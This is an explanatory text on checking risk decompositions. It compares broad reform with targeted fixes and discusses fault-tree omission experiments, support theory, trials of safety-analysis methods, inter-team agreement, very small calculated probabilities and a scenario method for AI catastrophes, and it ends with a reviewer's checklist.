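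UNU-EHS's *Turning over a new leaf* (2025) replies that people have changed deep habits and beliefs before. Many cultures once associated smoking with high status and even good health. After scientists exposed its dangers in the mid-twentieth century, public attitudes changed and governments restricted it. The number of smokers is now falling almost everywhere. The report also cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the report, 197 countries have ratified it, and the ozone layer should recover fully by 2066.

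These examples support targeted measures at least as much as they support deep reform. The Montreal Protocol restricted particular chemicals but did little to change rivalry between countries or the pursuit of profit. The change in attitudes to smoking was deeper, but it took decades, and the report acknowledges that it would have been less successful without new laws.

### Deep reform or a targeted fix

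The argument for deep reform is that targeted fixes can fall short. UNU-EHS reports research showing that people may produce more waste when they can recycle. It argues that societies should question the belief underlying the waste, that consuming more makes people happier. The main objection is that deep reform can take too long. A change in values that takes fifty years would come too late to address a risk that could materialise in ten.

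Suppose there are five separate catastrophic risks, each with a 1 percent chance of happening in the next 50 years, and half of each risk's probability comes from the same driver, such as hostility between great powers. The driver then contributes 0.5 percentage points to each risk, or 2.5 points in total. Cutting the driver by a fifth would remove 0.5 points in total, the same as halving one of the five risks directly.

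The two options are equal only on these figures. If the chance of each catastrophe is spread evenly over the 50 years, other assumptions give these results:

| Change to the example | Points removed by cutting the driver by a fifth | Points removed by halving one risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten risks share the driver | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One risk is 3%, and the fix targets that one | 0.70 | 1.50 |
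| The driver accounts for a fifth of each risk | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The reform takes 20 years to work, and the fix takes two | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The reform has a one in three chance of succeeding | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Half of the risk removed by the fix returns in another form | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Reform looks best when many risks of similar size share a cause, or when a targeted fix would mostly move the danger elsewhere. If one risk is much larger than the rest, or time is short, a targeted fix looks better. A reform that costs ten times as much as a targeted fix has to remove about ten times as much risk to be equally good value.

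The driver's share of each risk is probably the hardest figure to estimate. If that share could be anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths, cutting the driver by a fifth removes between 0.1 and 0.9 points. An error in the share may also skew the estimates for all five risks in the same direction, whereas a mistake about one targeted fix affects only that fix.

Reform can also create new dangers, such as surveillance that a dictator could use. Lawrence and colleagues point out that a system can settle into a harmful but very stable state, as slavery was for long periods. If a reform removed 0.5 percentage points of risk but added a 0.5 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, total risk would not fall.

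A government can do both if it can afford to. Halving one of the original five risks lowers the total from 5 to 4.5 percent, and cutting the driver by a fifth then lowers it to 4.05 percent. Together they remove 0.95 percentage points, almost the sum of their separate effects. The fix for the single risk could also reduce the danger while the slower reform of the driver takes effect.

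## Checking whether a decomposition is complete and repeatable

A government that compares a broad reform with a targeted fix relies on an analyst's list of causes. The list may be incomplete, and another analyst might have written a different one. Both problems are hard to see in a finished diagram, which shows only the causes the analyst thought of.

### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. They used a familiar event, a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. More specific causes, such as lights left on, appeared under these. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

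One group saw the whole tree, while two others saw versions missing three of the six branches. All participants read a warning that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Someone who allowed for the missing branches would have counted them under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

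| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up the shares that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". It measures whether the groups were consistent, not whether their estimates about cars were accurate. If the groups had been consistent, the branches missing from the first pruned tree would have added 39 points to "all other problems", but they added only about 6. Participants gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

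The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. They did slightly better than that description suggests, moving about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", against 16 percent for the students who saw the same pruned tree. These groups are small, so the difference may not mean much, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

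A second study repeated the finding. People in it who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of all kinds were less likely. This is more worrying because it means an incomplete tree can make the whole risk look smaller, as well as hiding some of its causes.

### Looking for the missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the effect. People may not think of causes the tree leaves out (availability), they may be unsure which causes belong in which branch (ambiguity), or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility), which is usually a sensible assumption about a diagram.

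Each explanation suggests a different precaution. If causes do not come to mind, reviewers should write their own list before they see the tree. If the branches are ambiguous, clearer definitions would help. If reviewers trust the author too much, it might help to tell them that someone has deliberately removed a branch and ask them to find it. None of these precautions takes much effort, so a cautious reviewer can use all three. Asking an expert whether the finished tree is complete is probably the least useful check, although it is the easiest to arrange.

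It also helps to know what experts tend to leave out. Slovic and colleagues list six kinds of omission, including human error and the shared causes that the Browns Ferry fire exposed. The other four are these:

- **How the whole system behaves.** Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.
- **How people respond to a safeguard.** Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people build on the flood plain. The average yearly damage can end up higher than it was before.
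- **Slow, cumulative effects.** People had long counted mining accidents as a cost of coal power, but it took much longer to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.
- **The limits of current science.** Farmers and others used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects.

A reviewer can turn each of these into a question. At the hypothetical dam, the second one would bring up the houses downstream.

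### Splitting a branch makes it look bigger

In the 1978 experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch of the tree seemed more important when they showed it as two separate branches. Adding more detail under the existing branches had only small effects.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory around this kind of result. In support theory, which they published in 1994, people judge a description by how much evidence comes to mind for it, called its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

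P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is that splitting a description into parts can increase its support, because each part reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked. Suppose someone asks an engineer what would probably cause the dam to overtop. "A spillway problem" has a support of 2 and everything else has a support of 6, so the judged probability is 2/8, or 25 percent. If the question splits the spillway problem into "a jammed gate" and "debris in the channel", each might have a support of 1.5. The judged probability then rises to 3/9, or 33 percent, although nothing about the dam has changed.

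The larger figure may be the better one, since the engineer may have forgotten about debris, but the estimate depends on how someone chose to draw the tree. Splitting alternatives under an OR gate tends to raise the total, while splitting one event into many steps under an AND gate tends to lower it, as it did in the long chains of estimates for AI catastrophes. An analyst can therefore raise or lower the estimate without new evidence, even unintentionally.

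A reviewer can test for this by asking one group to estimate the branch as a whole and another to estimate its parts. If the parts add up to much more than the whole, the estimates depend at least partly on how the branch was divided. Where records exist of how often the whole branch has occurred, they are the best way to settle the difference.

### Trials of different methods on the same system

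Some omissions come from the method rather than the analyst, so it is useful to compare how much different methods miss. Leveson has compared STPA with a standard aviation safety process for an aircraft's wheel brakes. The standard process includes fault trees, FMEA and a search for common causes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. But Leveson invented STPA, so she can be expected to use it more skilfully than other people would.

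*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a more independent trial at the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing any two of STPA, fault trees and FMEA. Sixteen master's students and five bachelor's students, all with some experience of software in embedded systems, worked in three randomly chosen groups of seven. The students applied the methods to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They all received step-by-step instructions and worked on paper, so that the quality of software tools would not affect the result.

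The students found the three methods about equally applicable, understandable and easy to use, but the methods differed significantly in how many different software safety requirements the students identified and how long they took. STPA covered more requirements than the older methods, but took longer for people with little or no experience of it.

This is useful but narrow evidence for STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted software requirements, which STPA is supposed to be good at finding. A trial that counted the combinations of broken parts that could cause an accident might have favoured fault trees. The extra time could also explain some of the extra requirements. A student who finds nine requirements in two hours is working faster than one who finds 12 in three, and might catch up with another hour.

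A count also cannot confirm Leveson's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more. The student with 12 requirements could have missed four of the other student's nine. To test the claim, researchers would have to match the findings one by one and ask engineers who know the system which are real and which are serious.

The result may not hold for other systems or other analysts. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues later applied FMEA to a car's forward-collision-avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Neither their case study nor the Stuttgart trial included HAZOP.

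Small trials are common in this field. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe earlier experiments on different kinds of fault tree, with groups of 7 to 27 people. Trials of this size can detect a large difference between methods but could easily miss a moderate one. They also provide little evidence of how a method performs over several months, with experienced staff and a system too large for one person to understand.

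For now, STPA is a reasonable choice for systems with a lot of software, though the case for using it as the only method is weak.

### Whether separate teams agree

Two teams may get different results even if they use the same method on the same system. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods. They see the purpose of these methods as making the analyst's judgements open to inspection, not removing them.

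This defence is stronger when the aim is to find causes than when it is to compare companies. Disagreement can even help in finding causes, because the owner of the dam can combine the two teams' lists and fix more problems. But it is a serious problem for a regulator comparing two companies, since one could appear safer only because its analysts drew a simpler diagram.

Carlucci and colleagues did not have a second team repeat their work, so they could not measure the disagreement. A company could do so fairly easily by giving two teams the same documents and keeping them apart until both have finished. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

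estimated total = (number found by team A × number found by team B) / number found by both

If team A finds 40 causes, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 are probably still missing.

The formula assumes that the teams miss causes independently, which is often untrue. Suppose a system has 40 obvious causes and 40 hidden ones. If both teams find all the obvious causes and none of the hidden ones, their lists match and the formula gives a total of 40 instead of 80. Two teams that have the same training and read the same procedures would both miss the duty manager's informal phone call. One team should include people with a different background, or at least someone who has worked at the dam at night.

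The teams also have to decide when two findings are the same. "The operator acts too late" and "approval takes two hours" might be one cause or two. The teams should settle such questions before anyone knows how the answers will affect the result.

For schemes that sort risks into categories, such as those for global catastrophes, plain percentages of agreement can mislead. Suppose two analysts agree on 70 percent of the risks they sort, and each puts 80 percent of them in the same one of two categories. If they had sorted the risks at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

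kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two analysts agree only slightly more often using the scheme than they would by chance.

To find out where the disagreement begins, a company could also let both teams first draw their own control structures, then give them a single agreed structure and ask them to list the unsafe control actions. If the teams agree only in the second exercise, most of the disagreement comes from how they draw the control structure, and more detailed rules for the later steps would not help much.

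### When the calculated probability is tiny

Even a team that has found many causes and agreed on them may have made a mistake in its reasoning. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability is the probability of the outcome if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may be flawed because the underlying theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the arithmetic contains a mistake. When the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide to the real risk.

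The full probability has two parts:

P(loss) = P(loss if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(loss if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

The first fault tree for the hypothetical dam gave 0.000014 overtoppings a year, but including the storm's effect on the power supply raised that to about 0.003. Suppose a reviewer who has not checked the tree thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it contains a flaw of that size. The estimate becomes:

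0.9 × 0.000014 + 0.1 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0003

That is about one overtopping in 3,200 years, a rate more than 20 times the calculated figure. About 96 percent of this estimate comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong, so checking the tree for flaws could change the estimate far more than reducing the calculated figure, even to zero.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people had feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists have not published a probability for this, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in a million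 chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is 1 in a billion. That is still tiny, but 10³¹ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The main difficulty with the argument is that both of those inputs are made up. It can show that a figure is too low, but not what the figure should be. Careless use of it could also make anything look dangerous, because no safety argument is certain and the loss of the whole world is large enough to outweigh almost any small probability. But a flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. The chance that a toaster will destroy the Earth is practically zero, even if someone makes a mistake calculating it. The probability of a loss if the safety argument is flawed should be what a sensible person would believe without that argument.

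A second argument that does not rely on the first can reduce the problem. Physicists also note that cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars at very high energies for billions of years without destroying them. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with the two gate motors, a shared cause would make this figure too low, for example if both arguments depended on the same mistaken theory.

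In one experiment on overconfidence that Slovic and colleagues describe, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong about 10 percent of the time. The participants were not experts and had nothing to calculate, so the figure does not carry over directly to engineering.

Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the actual height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been the right width and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 128. The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers may have relied on similar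 theories, but relying on similar theories can also make experts' agreement less reassuring.

### Events that nobody has imagined

When a fault tree is wrong, the cause is often an event that nobody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such events for advanced AI. It divides possible catastrophes into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. People can assign probabilities only to events in the first two groups, so the aim is to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

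The paper's model is a practice from American terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed imaginary attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI regularly:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing risks, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
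3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for events that have already happened as new cases occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on another story.

For example, suppose minor AI incidents happen twice a year and cost $10 million each, so the expected loss based on history alone is $20 million a year. The agency then describes a failure that would cost $10 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 200 chance each year. The expected loss rises to $70 million a year, of which $50 million comes from a failure that has never happened.

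Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. That makes sense because someone who has spent a month on a story may want others to find it plausible. They also want stories to include the points where a different action by a person or an AI would have prevented the disaster. This makes the method similar to root cause analysis, since each point suggests a safeguard. The process could also calm people, because a vague fear sometimes seems much less likely to come true once someone has to describe each step.

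Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely danger makes it seem more likely, because it becomes easier to imagine. They give the example of the recombinant DNA debate, in which researchers raised remote risks and then regretted it as the public grew alarmed. Ten vivid stories about AI would probably raise the estimated risk more than one general description of the same dangers, for the same reason that splitting a branch raises it.

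The level of detail causes another difficulty. An insurer can estimate the damage from a bomb on a named street corner at 11:00 on a Tuesday, but the probability of exactly that event is practically zero. Underwriters therefore have to decide which similar events the scenario represents, and two underwriters could easily choose differently.

The mathematical model behind the proposal assumes that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, and that the record contains all the detail the underwriters need. Organisations often forget events or record too little detail, and even a recorded event may not help if reviewers have ruled it out, as they did at Oroville Dam. An agency would therefore need to keep rejected stories, record why it rejected them, and look at them again when conditions change.

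The process also cannot show how many events nobody has thought of. An agency could count the new causes each round produces, but a decline from 20 to 9 to 4 over the first three rounds could mean either that the search is nearly complete or that the writers are running out of ideas. Bringing in new writers would help to tell which. Counting entries in a catalogue is no better a measure of coverage, because the entries overlap. Jackson and colleagues make this point about a large public database of AI risks, and they list both coverage and the validation of risk models as open questions for the field.

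### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use these tests on a fault tree, an STPA or an accident report, though not every test applies to all three. The last column describes what the reviewer would see in the document.

| Test | Fault it detects | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the loss without naming a cause | The definition excludes some routes to the loss | The statement of the loss includes a culprit or a mechanism, such as "misaligned" or "flood" |
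| Write a list of causes before reading the analysis | Missing branches | "Other" is absent or very small, and nobody explains its size |
| Find a place for every known accident and near miss | Missing branches | A real incident does not fit anywhere |
| Ask someone who does the work to describe a normal shift | The diagram shows the official procedure, not the real one | Every source is a manual, a policy or a manager |
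| Choose one event, such as a storm or a budget cut, and mark everything it would affect | Shared causes | The analysis multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards without saying why they are independent |
| Ask how each controller would find out that it was wrong | Missing feedback | A command has no information coming back |
| Add up the delays between a warning and its effect | Safeguards that work but act too late | Each delay has a limit, but the total does not |
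| Imagine the same system two years later | Gradual decline and changes in behaviour | Every cause is a sudden event, and people act the same way after a safeguard is added |
| Merge some branches and split others | Estimates that depend on the layout | The most detailed branches also have the highest probabilities |
| Estimate the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake | False precision | The result is far smaller than that chance, or its range reflects only uncertain inputs |
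| Ask who could change each final cause | The analysis stopped too early or went too far | The causes end at "human error" or at "competition", with no one named who could act |
| Have a second team repeat part of the work | Results that depend on the analyst | The document does not record the choices its authors made or the options they rejected |

A reviewer with only an afternoon should start by checking the decomposition against past incidents and looking for shared causes, since both tests need little more than the document and a list of accidents. Having a second team repeat the decomposition costs far more, but it is worth the money when a regulator will use the result to compare companies, or when the calculated risk is the main reason for going ahead.
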